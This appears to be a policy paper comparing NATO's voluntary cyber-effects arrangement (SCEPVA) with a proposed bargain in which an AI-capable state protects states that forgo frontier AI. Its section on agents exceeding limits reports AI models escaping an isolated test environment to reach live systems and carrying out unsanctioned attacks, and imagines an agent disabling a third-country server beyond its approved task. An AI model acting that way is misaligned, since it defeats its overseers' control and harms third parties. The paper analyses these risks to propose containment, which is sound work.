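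Kallberg, Arnold and Hamilton want pairs of friendly states to settle the terms before a war. Their proposal, published by JAPCC, is modelled on the Common Criteria, an international system under which states accept one another's security certificates for computer products. Each cyber tool would get a grade from 1 to 7 on two scales. The first rates its expected effect, from publicly known tools up to highly specialised secret ones. The second rates the danger that it spreads out of control, with self-spreading worms at the top. The states would also agree on classes of target, such as air defence.

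In one example, state X agrees to give state Y air-defence tools up to level 5 for effect and level 3 for spread. Y is more protective of its best tools but less worried about spread, so it offers X up to level 3 for effect and level 5 for spread. Neither has to reveal in advance what it owns. When war comes, Y asks for the strongest tool the agreement allows, and X hands one over at once.

This would remove much of the political delay, but it would mean transferring the tool itself, which is what states are most reluctant to do and what SCEPVA lets them avoid. The scale for effect also mostly measures how secret and specialised a tool is, not how likely it is to work on a given night. Y might receive an excellent tool and still have no access to the network. A more modest version could keep the advance approval and drop the transfer. A's government could decide in peacetime that its own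 operators may disrupt military supply networks for up to six hours during an approved NATO operation, if lawyers clear each target.

NATO's arrangements for space suggest another partial remedy. NATO does not command its members' space capabilities, but its space component draws up a joint statement of requirements that follows SACEUR's plans, so nations can see what to offer and when, as JAPCC's *Regaining the High Ground* describes. A similar list for cyber could include disrupting rail logistics in the first week of a war. Allies could then begin work on access without reporting what they had. If the list leaked, the adversary would learn where to look for intruders, so the list would have to be fairly general, which would make it less useful.

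Some Europeans may prefer to share cyber capabilities among themselves. CEPA has asked whether European states might develop joint offensive cyber capabilities through the EU, while noting that members' existing capacity varies. Members would be as reluctant to share secrets with such a force as with a NATO-owned one, and it would lack British and American secrets.

### The case that the design is deliberate

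Jensen calls SCEPVA a pragmatic way to ease the dilemma, and C2COE similarly defends it as a deliberate choice. Their argument is persuasive on one important point, that abolishing SCEPVA would not make allies more open. The secrecy comes from the nature of the capabilities and from members' interests. Abolishing SCEPVA would leave a commander with no agreed way to ask for help. The arrangement also lets NATO rehearse requests and improve its procedures while members slowly decide how much to tell one another.

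Jensen reports that NATO considers SCEPVA not the most effective way to use members' combined potential. The passage he cites in AJP-3.20 is milder, and describes a constraint more than it judges the whole arrangement. NATO states there that integrating forces is generally the most effective way to conduct operations and that this "may not be feasible" for SCEPVA.

Jacobsen doubts that cyber operations belong in a military planning cycle at all, and thinks they do more good when they run alongside a campaign, irritating and confusing the enemy without having to take effect at a fixed time. *Cyber offense in NATO*, a 2021 article in the journal International Affairs, adds that integrating cyber effects does little to strengthen NATO's deterrence, and is particularly sceptical that it would deter hostile activity short of war. If they are right, the commander should ask for fewer effects at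 exact times and more that are useful whenever they arrive, though this would suit a long war better than the air operation at 04:00.

Jensen also expects allies to become more willing to share as the danger grows, and suggests that Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 may have had this effect. No public evidence confirms this. Greater willingness in a crisis would help with decisions that ministers can take in a day, such as releasing a tool or warning an ally about a conflict. It would help much less if no ally had gained the necessary access before the war.

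## What an AI-capable state could volunteer to protect a restraining state

Under SCEPVA, a NATO member gives a commander the result of a cyber operation but keeps the means of producing it. A state with the most advanced AI could make a similar offer to a state that agrees not to develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The provider would keep its models, run them on its own computers, and decide whether to act. It could use them to repair flaws in the restraining state's systems, warn it of threats, help it during an attack, or knock an attacker's server offline.

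No government appears to have offered a restraining state this kind of protection. The closest arrangements are 2026 programmes in which American companies let foreign defenders use restricted models. Anyone designing such a bargain would have to draw on those programmes and on NATO's experience.

### Why send results instead of models

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. A state with a copy could run the model without anyone's permission, train it further and strip out its safeguards. Unlike a software patch, weights given in return for restraint would leave the restraining state with the kind of system it had promised not to develop, and would give spies one more copy to steal.

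AI-capable states could go further and offer access to advanced AI chips. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, treats this access as a key incentive for states to join an international agreement on AI. The chips would let a restraining state run defensive models itself, without waiting for a foreign government. But states also need such chips to train frontier models, so inspectors would have to check how the recipient used them.

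Remote access is a middle option. The recipient's staff give instructions to a model that runs on the provider's computers. The provider can cut the connection at any time, but the recipient could use the model to look for flaws in a neighbour's systems, or train its own model on the answers. In a stricter version, the provider's staff would operate the model and send only finished work.

The provider would also lose less than a NATO ally does when its help exposes a method, because a model that has found one flaw can look for another. The exception is a flaw that the provider's own intelligence service is using, perhaps against the recipient. Reporting that flaw would end the spying, and if the provider withheld it, the recipient might never know.

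### What frontier models could do by 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about twenty hours. In AISI's results from May 2026, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. That version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

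These ranges are small networks with no active defenders. The model starts with a foothold in the network and is not penalized for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that a model can carry out a long attack once it is inside. They are weaker evidence that it could break into a well-defended network, which is often the slowest part of a volunteered NATO operation.

Capability kept rising after May. In tests by the security company Irregular, OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 offensive challenges built on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

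Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, concludes that a country with weaker AI than its adversaries accepts an intolerable security deficit. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) are more cautious in *Sovereign by necessity*, noting that the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, and that AI does not yet get attackers into systems with sound basic security. A restraining state could therefore do much to protect itself through ordinary maintenance, although they expect its exposure to grow as models improve.

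Any advantage the provider offers may be brief, because some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. In its 2025 evaluations, AISI found that these open-weight models trailed the frontier on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months. It later measured smaller gaps, but warned that these did not predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview. In July 2026, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. An agreement would have to settle whether a restraining state may use open-weight models. If so, that state would need the provider only for harder work, but its attackers could download the same models.

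### Four kinds of help compared

The entries in this table are inferences, because no such agreement exists.

| Help | What the provider discloses | What the recipient opens | How fast it must come | Could it spread capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing vulnerabilities | The flaw and a repair | Source code and system settings | Weeks for routine work, hours once attackers know the flaw | Little, if the provider runs the model |
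| Emergency incident response | Where the intruder is and how to remove it | Live networks, logs, perhaps administrator rights | Minutes to hours | Little, though staff may learn techniques |
| Warning and attribution | A conclusion and some evidence | Nothing for a general warning, logs for a specific one | Before the attack for a warning, days or weeks for attribution | Hardly at all |
| Disrupting an attacker's systems | The result | Little or nothing | Hours, if the provider already has access | Not to the recipient, but the attacker may capture the code |

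### Finding and fixing vulnerabilities

This work has the best public evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 mostly American organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. By Anthropic's own count, those partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by the time it expanded the programme, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*.

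European agencies have reported smaller but more closely checked results. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, took part in a review that used frontier models to find flaws in 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 of the potential flaws and confirmed 95% of them. Poland's CERT Polska used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of a widely used router and confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes stopped attacks it had already observed.

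The provider has to disclose each flaw so the recipient can repair it, but it can keep the model and its instructions secret. The recipient normally has to supply its source code, except for open-source software, which anyone can read. Anthropic offers open-source projects free regular scans. A provider could likewise scan the open-source software that a restraining state uses, without seeing the state's networks, although the repairs would also protect that state's adversaries.

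Woodward and Rogoyski think the immediate problem may be that models find flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that Glasswing has not yet reduced cyber risk enough. An electricity company may have to wait months for a maintenance shutdown before it can update a control system, so a provider that sent it 500 patches might mainly add to its backlog. The provider could also send engineers to work on site, as Anthropic plans to do for infrastructure defenders.

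A long queue becomes more dangerous as attackers speed up. Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber and digital transformation, said new tools could cut the time between finding a vulnerability and exploiting it from perhaps weeks to perhaps a few hours, according to the Romanian news outlet Digi24. He added that defenders may need to fix flaws within minutes of finding them. That would be hard for a company that has to shut down a power station before it can fix a flaw.

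### Emergency incident response

Suppose an intruder starts switching off a restraining state's electricity substations. The provider's AI could read the logs, work out which accounts the intruder controls and recommend which computers to disconnect. It would need administrator rights on the grid's live network to disconnect them itself.

Two governments cannot negotiate those rights at short notice. A process like SCEPVA's, which some specialists expect to take days or weeks, would be too slow. The provider and the recipient would have to decide which systems the AI may access, connect it to them and rehearse, all in advance.

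NATO is reaching similar conclusions about its own dependence on companies. At a conference in Brussels on 18 November 2026, Ellermann-Kingombe called for exercises that "realistically" test priorities, information-sharing and "surge support" (The Brussels Times, 2026). He also wanted NATO to practise working without its AI tools in case they fail, according to Italpress' *La Nato rafforzerà la cooperazione con l'industria per una difesa cyber strategica*. A restraining state would need that practice even more, since its tools would belong to someone else. Its engineers should be able to run the grid by hand if the connection to those tools fails.

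The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity* reports that OpenAI's agreement with NATO, announced the day before that conference, includes help investigating possible attacks. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* quotes Dylan Browne, who heads the agency that runs NATO's networks, as saying such models detect threats "at machine speed". Even with fast detection, someone who knows the local grid still has to judge whether disconnecting a substation would do more harm than leaving the intruder there for ten minutes.

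### Warning and attribution

A company that runs a frontier model can sometimes detect an attack because the attackers are its customers. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations, and attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work but invented some results, which the human operators had to check.

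If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, Anthropic would have had no such records, so this source of warnings is likely to shrink as open-weight models improve. The warnings may also be slow. Anthropic disclosed the campaign publicly in November, two months after detecting it, and a restraining state would want a private warning much sooner.

Warnings require the least from the recipient. The provider could tell the recipient to expect an attack on a certain type of router that night without seeing any of its systems. But the recipient would have to share logs to learn whether the attackers were already inside.

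Attribution can usually wait longer, but it needs better evidence. A government that wants to expel diplomats or impose sanctions has to judge for itself who was responsible. The provider may refuse to explain how it knows, for the same reason that NATO allies protect their sources. The recipient would then have to act on the provider's word or do nothing.

### Disrupting an attacker's systems

Here the arrangement would most resemble SCEPVA. The provider's operators would use AI to break into the attacker's server and stop it, and the restraining state might learn only that the attack had ended. At least one AI-capable state may already work this way. The US National Security Agency uses Mythos for offensive cyber operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers on site, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering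 NSA offensive cyber ops*. It is unclear whether the engineers take part in active operations.

AI might shorten the search for a way into the attacker's server, but AISI's range tests don't measure this because they begin after the break-in. A provider without existing access might still need weeks to get in. The model would stay in the provider's data centre, so the capability most likely to spread is the code it writes. Some of that code would run on the attacker's machines, where the attacker, but not the restraining state, could copy and adapt it.

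AI companies can also disrupt some attacks without breaking into any systems, by closing the accounts of attackers who rent their models. This is fast and avoids most of the legal problems of a volunteered cyber operation, but it stops working as soon as the attackers switch to another model.

### The recipient's secrets

Defensive help reverses the secrecy problem in SCEPVA, because the recipient has to open its networks to the provider. A complete list of unrepaired flaws in the recipient's power grid, for example, would help an attacker as much as it would help the engineers fixing them.

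In June 2026 a US official said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during a test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). The US government was letting an American company's model examine its systems, whereas a restraining state would have to let in a foreign model, knowing that the provider's intelligence service might see the results.

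Even safeguards adopted in good faith can expose the recipient's data. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company keeps customer data from its model Fable 5 for 30 days to study and stop attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. This is a reasonable way to catch misuse, but if the same rule applied to a restraining state's grid software, a foreign company would hold copies of that software for a month.

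A recipient worried about spying could ask the provider to install the model in a sealed data centre on the recipient's territory. This would keep the recipient's data at home, but it would also put frontier weights in a country that had agreed not to develop frontier AI. The provider would then have to worry about the weights being stolen.

A less ambitious arrangement would limit what the provider sees. The recipient could send copies of selected code, remove names from its logs, install every patch itself and exclude its most sensitive military systems. These limits would barely affect routine scanning but could badly slow an emergency response. A recipient might reasonably give the provider access to its water and electricity networks but not to its defence ministry.

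The recipient's consent at least simplifies the legal position. A provider that repairs a restraining state's networks with permission does not have to argue about sovereignty, whereas an ally that breaks into a server in a third country may have to.

### When AI agents exceed their limits

SCEPVA relies on a volunteering ally to control its operators. That control is less certain with AI agents, which take many actions with little supervision. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left what it believed was an isolated test environment and reached another company's live systems. AISI also reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent in one of its cyber tests, and found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

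Woodward and Rogoyski object to calling the July models "rogue" because they think the models pursued the goal they were given and people failed to enforce any boundaries. They see this as a containment problem, which organisations can work on without owning a frontier model. This is useful to a restraining state, which controls its own networks even if it does not control the AI. Their argument also means that a provider cannot rely on instructions alone.

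Suppose a minister in the provider state approves an agent to remove an intruder from a foreign power grid. The agent traces the intruder to a server in a third country and disables the server. The minister now has to explain a cyber attack after approving only a repair. The provider state would probably be responsible for the attack, since its own officials deployed the agent.

The recipient could reduce this risk by blocking the agent from connecting to anything outside the grid, keeping a full record of what it does, and holding a switch that cuts it off. Under SCEPVA only the volunteering ally has such a switch, but here the recipient has reason to hold one because its own substations are at risk.

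Human approval would help too, but it would take time. NATO's deputy secretary general, Radmila Shekerinska, has called for human oversight of AI "at all times", according to The Brussels Times' *NATO urges defence tech firms to act as 'partners' in global security*. If defenders have only minutes, a person cannot approve every step. The agent could, for example, isolate a single office computer on its own but need an engineer's approval before acting on a substation's systems.

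### The companies that own the models

Unlike a NATO member's cyber unit, the most capable American models belong to companies, so the US government would need contracts or legal powers before it could pledge the models' use.

The government has already used legal powers to withhold models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted "trusted partners" from the order for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department ended the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

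The legal basis was disputed. The law firm Mayer Brown said the department's decision to treat remote access to a model as an export was novel, since official opinions from 2009 to 2014 had said that remote access to software was not an export. An American customer with employees in Canada sued. The speed of the order may matter more to a restraining state than the outcome of the case. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

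A government needs different legal powers to force a company to help than to stop it. The US Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put national defence orders ahead of other work, and it defines national defence to include critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations. It is unclear whether this would cover running an AI model for a foreign electricity company.

A willing company would make a better partner, but companies set their own limits on how their models are used. Anthropic tried to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous drones, and the Pentagon responded by classifying it as a supply chain risk. A contract for foreign protection would have to specify which uses the company accepts, who pays if the AI breaks something, and what happens when the company retires a model. It would also have to reserve computing power. NATO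 alone has used up to 300 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process, in a month of its work with OpenAI. If several restraining states were attacked at once, they would compete for computing power with one another and with the protecting state's own hospitals and banks.

### Offers to foreign defenders in 2026

Companies have offered access to restricted models well beyond the United States. Project Glasswing added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries in June, reportedly including NATO and ENISA, according to Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI*. The Decoder reported that ENISA's terms were still under negotiation. OpenAI has provided its cyber models to NATO, ENISA and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland through its Daybreak programme. Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to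 protect civilian infrastructure.

The strongest tools go to fewer users. OpenAI gave only some Daybreak partners a version of GPT-5.6 that is less likely to refuse risky tasks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Americans may also get access first. OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access for defenders with few resources, starting in the United States, with partners abroad to follow.

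These programmes give defenders a model to use remotely, whereas the provider in the proposed bargain would do the work itself. They are also offers from companies, and their announcements do not require any country to give up frontier AI, as the bargain would. OpenAI said that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", as CyberScoop reported. A government that protected only restraining states would be making that kind of decision.

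Governments have also offered knowledge. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, said other countries wanted to learn from AISI's evaluations and that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Such knowledge would help a restraining state judge the danger, but it would not repair any software.

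### Proposals that link restraint and protection

Several authors have proposed parts of such a bargain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from 2025, would ban all parties from developing artificial superintelligence. It compares this ban with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a few states keep the weapons that the others renounce. The bargain modelled on SCEPVA would be closer to the nuclear treaty, because the provider would keep frontier AI.

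Two other proposals concern promises by the leading states. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes "sovereignty guarantees", which would assure other states that a leading state's AI development will not threaten their security, and considers extending them to states without nuclear weapons. It warns that a lagging state could accept such a guarantee and later be at a massive technological and economic disadvantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses, as a more speculative idea, "foreclosure guarantees" in which the United States might forgo AI capable of devastating cyber attacks. For rivals to believe such a guarantee, the United States would have to show them that it had no secret systems or data centres.

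These are mainly promises by a leading state not to use its power against others. A restraining state would also want help against third parties. A provider that gave up advanced cyber attacks could still find flaws, respond to incidents and issue warnings, but it would be less able to disable an attacker's server for the recipient.

Work on "middle powers" deals more directly with protection. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) sees a case for countries to seek protection through close access to American or Chinese technology, but warns that aligning with either power does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated access guarantees alongside open-weight models, pooled regional capability and basic security. Both discuss access to models rather than a provider that defends other states itself. The full bargain,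 restraint in return for protective results, is an inference from the NATO arrangement and these proposals, and none of these sources should be read as endorsing it.

Leicht argues in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* that a middle power may have to offer a strategic contribution before a great power will share its security-relevant models. Restraint could be that contribution. But Leicht also thinks almost no middle power can build frontier AI, and a great power might offer little in return for a promise not to build it from a state that could not do so anyway. It would gain most from restraint by the few states that could build a frontier model, which would also be giving up the most.

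## Whether a promise that can be refused would persuade a state to restrain

A state that agreed not to build frontier AI would give up the technology from the first day. If the protection followed SCEPVA's terms, the provider would give up very little until an attack came, and could then decide not to help. Some states might still accept this, but only if help would come often enough and do enough good to outweigh what they gave up.

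### The case for leaving the provider free to refuse

Voluntary terms make it easier for providers to join. NATO collected nine offers of offensive cyber operations within about two years, and most of the public ones were conditional. Nine governments probably would not have accepted a duty to attack whichever network a NATO commander chose. A binding promise could also pull an AI-capable state into a war, for example if it had to disable the servers of a nuclear-armed state that had attacked a restraining state's power grid.

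A government is also more likely to keep a modest promise. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that states are more likely to violate an AI agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. He is writing about states that accept limits on their own AI development, but a provider that had to send its best engineers abroad during a crisis at home would feel similar pressure to break its promise.

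A provider protects its secrets and stops its capability from spreading mainly by operating the capability itself. The right to refuse, which is also supposed to serve these aims, matters much less. A provider could bind itself to scan a restraining state's grid software every week and still keep its model on its own systems.

Offensive help is the exception. If a restraining state could order a cyber attack that the provider had to carry out, that state could use a frontier capability without owning one, and its neighbours would have good reason to object. The case for letting the provider refuse is therefore strong for attacks on someone else's systems and fairly weak for repairs to the recipient's own.

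### What NATO's volunteers have around them

The main objection is that SCEPVA operates within an alliance whose members are bound by Article 5 and plan operations together under SACEUR. If one member refuses a cyber request, the commander still has aircraft and missiles. NATO also has Cyber Rapid Reaction Teams, which can help a member once the North Atlantic Council approves, as Crowther notes in his Atlantic Council article.

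A volunteering ally often has its own troops in the operation, so it suffers too if the operation fails, and it will need the other allies' help some day. A provider that is far stronger than the restraining state may never need anything from that state.

A restraining state outside any alliance may have only the promise to rely on. If the provider refuses, no other force steps in, and the state has already given up building its own AI.

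The best reply is that powerful states do help countries they have no treaty duty to defend. Ukraine was not an ally, but from December 2021 to February 2022, in the weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion, US Cyber Command worked with its Ukrainian counterpart to strengthen important networks and find vulnerabilities, according to C4ISRNET. The head of Cyber Command later told Congress that the work had been effective.

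The provider can end this kind of help whenever it wants. *Cyber Solidarity in the Making* (Alatalu, 2025), a paper for an Estonian think tank, claims that the US defence secretary abruptly halted Cyber Command's assistance to Ukraine in early 2025. This may overstate what happened, since press reports at the time described only a pause in planning cyber operations against Russia, and the Pentagon denied even that. But Ukraine had no agreement that such a halt would have breached, and a state that restrained in return for protection on SCEPVA's terms would not have one either.

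The objection matters less for states that are already the provider's allies. A NATO member that gave up frontier AI in return for American help would still have Article 5 if the help failed, but a non-aligned state such as India would not.

### Four promises compared

Governments have kept very different amounts of discretion when promising to protect one another. Two promises from NATO and two made to states without nuclear weapons are useful examples.

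| Promise | Settled in advance | Decided on the day |
|---|---|---|
| NATO nuclear sharing | Storage, aircraft, training, procedures for releasing the weapons | Whether the United States releases them |
| NATO's cyber incident support | Whom to contact, and a clearing house for requests | Whether any ally helps, and how |
| Security Council Resolution 984 | The nuclear powers will seek Council action after nuclear aggression or the threat of it | Whether the Council acts, and how |
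| Budapest Memorandum | A similar promise to Ukraine, and a duty to consult | Whether anyone sends help |

Under nuclear sharing, the United States keeps nuclear bombs in Europe that allied aircraft could drop in a war. *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about 100 of these bombs were at six bases in five countries. According to NATO, the United States has "absolute control and custody" of them, and allies contribute the aircraft voluntarily. Any use would therefore need an American decision, so the arrangement looks as discretionary as SCEPVA.

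The preparation is much more thorough, however. The United States has a written agreement with each host country on storing, guarding and releasing the weapons. The two countries' armed services also have a more technical agreement. American squadrons at allied bases maintain the bombs and would hand them over if ordered. The allies also practise every year. Belgium hosted the 2022 exercise, which involved 14 countries and up to 60 aircraft.

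The allies can see the bombs, the American personnel and the rehearsals. These don't prove that a president would release the weapons, but withdrawing the promise would take time and everyone would notice. A provider of AI protection could cut off a remote connection in minutes without moving anyone, so its promise would need some other visible commitment.

A congressional investigation in 1960 found that some allies could have launched American nuclear weapons on their own, according to Kristensen and colleagues, so the United States fitted the weapons with coded locks. During the talks that led to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it also assured the Soviet Union that it would never give up its veto over launching them. This right to refuse reassured Moscow that West Germany was not getting a nuclear force. An AI-capable state might have to give a restraining state's rivals a similar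 assurance about offensive cyber operations.

NATO's cyber incident support is closer to what a state that restrained itself would ask for in an emergency. The allies agreed at their Madrid summit in 2022 to build it "on a voluntary basis and using national assets", as quoted by The Record, and launched it at Vilnius a year later. An ally under serious cyber attack asks NATO for help, and NATO puts it in touch with allies that have offered malware analysis, threat intelligence or digital forensics. Experts can work remotely, without waiting for travel or diplomatic clearance.

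In April 2025, NATO rehearsed this mechanism with officials from 20 allies. Participants told Alatalu that senior decision-makers needed to know it existed, and that countries were wary of letting foreign experts into their critical infrastructure. The supporting ally decides how much help it is willing to give. The mechanism can therefore help a state find support faster, but it doesn't guarantee that any ally will provide it.

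The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 984 in April 1995, a month before the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended the treaty indefinitely. Under the resolution, if a treaty member without nuclear weapons suffers nuclear aggression or is threatened with it, the five nuclear powers are to bring the matter to the Council at once and seek help for the victim. All five are permanent members, so any of them can veto that help, even if it is the attacker.

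The Budapest Memorandum, formally the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession* (1994), followed the same pattern. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. But they promised to seek Security Council action to help Ukraine only if it became the victim of aggression, or a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used". They also promised to consult if a question arose about any of these commitments.

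In return for the assurances in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, Ukraine gave up about 1,900 Soviet strategic warheads, according to Euromaidan Press' *We do not trust empty pledges anymore*. The memorandum's clause on UN Security Council action covered only nuclear aggression or threats, so it did not apply when Russia annexed Crimea with conventional forces in 2014. Even if Russia's nuclear threats after 2022 met the clause's terms, Russia could have vetoed any help from the Council. Ukraine's foreign minister has since said that Ukraine trusts "the strength of our army and weapons" more than pledges.

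The memorandum's wording also encouraged different expectations. Its English title refers to security "assurances", while the Russian and Ukrainian titles use words that mean "guarantees", and all three texts are equally authentic. But the clauses themselves are much the same in each language, and none obliges a signatory to send weapons or troops.

Ukraine is still an imperfect warning. Moscow controlled the launch codes for those warheads, so Ukraine would have struggled to use them. After 2022, the United States and Britain also sent Ukraine far more help than they had promised. But they chose to send it, and a state deciding whether to give up frontier AI cannot know whether a provider would make the same choice ten years later.

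The narrow trigger would be particularly bad to copy. If a provider promised to help only against attacks that used frontier AI, a victim whose power grid was down might have to prove which tools the attacker had used. A trigger based on the damage, such as the loss of electricity to a city, would be easier to apply.

### When the provider is the danger

Russia was one of the states that promised to respect Ukraine's borders. A provider of AI protection could also become the attacker after months of studying the recipient's networks for weaknesses. None of SCEPVA's terms deals with this risk, because NATO members generally assume that they will not attack one another.

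*Demonstrating Restraint* gives two reasons to doubt a promise from a state with powerful AI. The first, which it calls the power shift problem, is that the state may become so much stronger that its present conduct is a poor guide to how it will act later. A loss of trade or reputation that deters it today might seem trivial once AI has made it far richer. The second, the type shift problem, is that leaders are replaced, and even those who stay may want different things once they have more power.

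The usual remedy is to make the promise public, because breaking it then damages a government's reputation. According to the paper, American voters would be unlikely to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States gained from breaking it. Voters might care more about a promise to a friendly state, but a weak friendly state would have fewer ways of its own to punish the provider.

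The best reply is that refusing the bargain does not make the provider weaker. A state that could never have built frontier AI is exposed to the provider's power whether or not it signs. By signing, it can at least get the provider to promise separately not to attack it, and limit which networks the provider may enter. The reassurance may also not have to last forever, since, as *Demonstrating Restraint* points out, rivals might expect to catch up or find other advantages.

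That reply is much less convincing for a state that could build frontier AI, because the state would give up one of its few means of resisting the provider while relying on that provider for protection.

### When restraint is hard to reverse

A state that stops trusting the promise could start building frontier AI again, but this would take far longer than a cyber attack. According to Finke, the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest plan for one that uses a gigawatt of power is twelve months. The state would also need chips, engineers and recent experience of training large models.

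The state might also be unable to catch up with the leaders. Finke estimates that China, which is trying hard to keep up, is around seven months behind the United States. A state that had stopped for five years would be much further behind.

The best reply is to make restraint less complete. The state could keep its researchers, run smaller models, and agree to a fixed term that it must actively renew. Finke recommends a fixed period for a broader agreement among the major powers, after which a new organisation would set conditions for safe development. A fixed term here would let the restraining state judge the provider's record before renewing.

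But the easier it is for a state to resume, the less the provider gains from its restraint. A country with a full research team and an idle data centre could become a competitor within a year. The provider would probably want inspections and might offer less protection.

### An illustration of when restraint pays

The following numbers are invented to show how the parts of the decision fit together. They are not estimates of the value of any real agreement.

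Suppose restraint brings a state benefits worth 2, perhaps through trade or access to chips. The state has a 10% chance of suffering an attack that would do damage worth 100, so its expected loss without protection is 10. Restraint without protection is therefore worth 2 − 10, or −8.

Not restraining is worth −5. The figure is negative because the state would still face some danger and would have to pay for its own AI programme. Other states might also punish it. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for example, states that stayed out would lose access to advanced AI chips.

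Suppose that help arrives with probability q and, when it does, averts a share e of the loss. Restraint is then worth 2 − 10(1 − qe), which is at least as good as the alternative, worth −5, if qe is at least 0.3. The promise has to remove at least 3 of the 10 points of expected loss because restraint without protection is 3 points worse than the alternative.

If help averts half the loss, it must arrive at least 60% of the time. If it averts three quarters, 40% is enough. If it comes so late that it averts only 30%, it must arrive every time.

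The earlier illustration with five NATO volunteers gives some chances to compare with that 60%. The table assumes that help averts half the loss.

| Who might help | Chance that help arrives | Value of restraint | Better than −5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | −8.0 | No |
| One provider | 30% | −6.5 | No |
| Five with a shared obstacle | 58% | −5.1 | No |
| Five with half the chance of that obstacle | 78% | −4.1 | Yes |
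| Five acting independently | 83% | −3.8 | Yes |

Restraint is worthwhile with five independent providers, but not quite worthwhile with five that tend to refuse together. Adding more providers would not quite close the gap while the shared obstacle remained. The size of the gap depends on the numbers chosen, but in general a state that simply counted its protectors could badly overestimate its safety.

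The result also depends on how bad not restraining would be for the state. If not restraining were worth −3, help that averted half the loss would have to arrive every time for restraint to break even. If it were worth −8, restraint would break even with no help. A country with little prospect of building frontier AI might therefore sign in return for fairly weak protection, while a country close to the frontier would probably want much more.

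A promise can also be valuable without being used, because potential attackers who believe it may attack less often. With five providers and a shared obstacle, a fall in the chance of attack from 10% to 9.8% would make restraint worthwhile. If the chance fell to 7%, the state would do equally well with or without restraint, even if no help ever came. But an attacker could test the promise with a small attack, and if providers publicly refused to help, the promise might no longer deter later attacks.

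Restraint could also make an attack more likely, by showing that the state will not have advanced AI of its own. If the chance of an attack rose to 12%, restraint would only roughly break even, even with five independent providers.

### Changes that would make help more reliable

The provider's government could approve some kinds of help in advance. For example, it might decide in peacetime that its AI may isolate infected computers on a restraining state's grid whenever that state's engineers ask. A minister could still withdraw the approval, but would have to act to stop the help, whereas under SCEPVA a minister who does nothing has in effect refused.

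A provider that approves help in advance cannot judge each case on its merits, including whether the recipient provoked the attack. That loss is tolerable for repairs on the recipient's own networks but much more serious for attacks on a third country's servers. A provider with rules like Denmark's might also need a vote in parliament for such attacks.

A guaranteed minimum of defensive help would go further. The provider could owe the restraining state regular scans of its software, repairs for any flaws found, warnings of detected attacks, and a set number of hours of emergency work each year. Suppose this minimum reliably averts 20% of the loss, and further voluntary help raises the total to 50% when it arrives. In the illustration, the voluntary help would have to arrive only a third of the time, instead of 60%.

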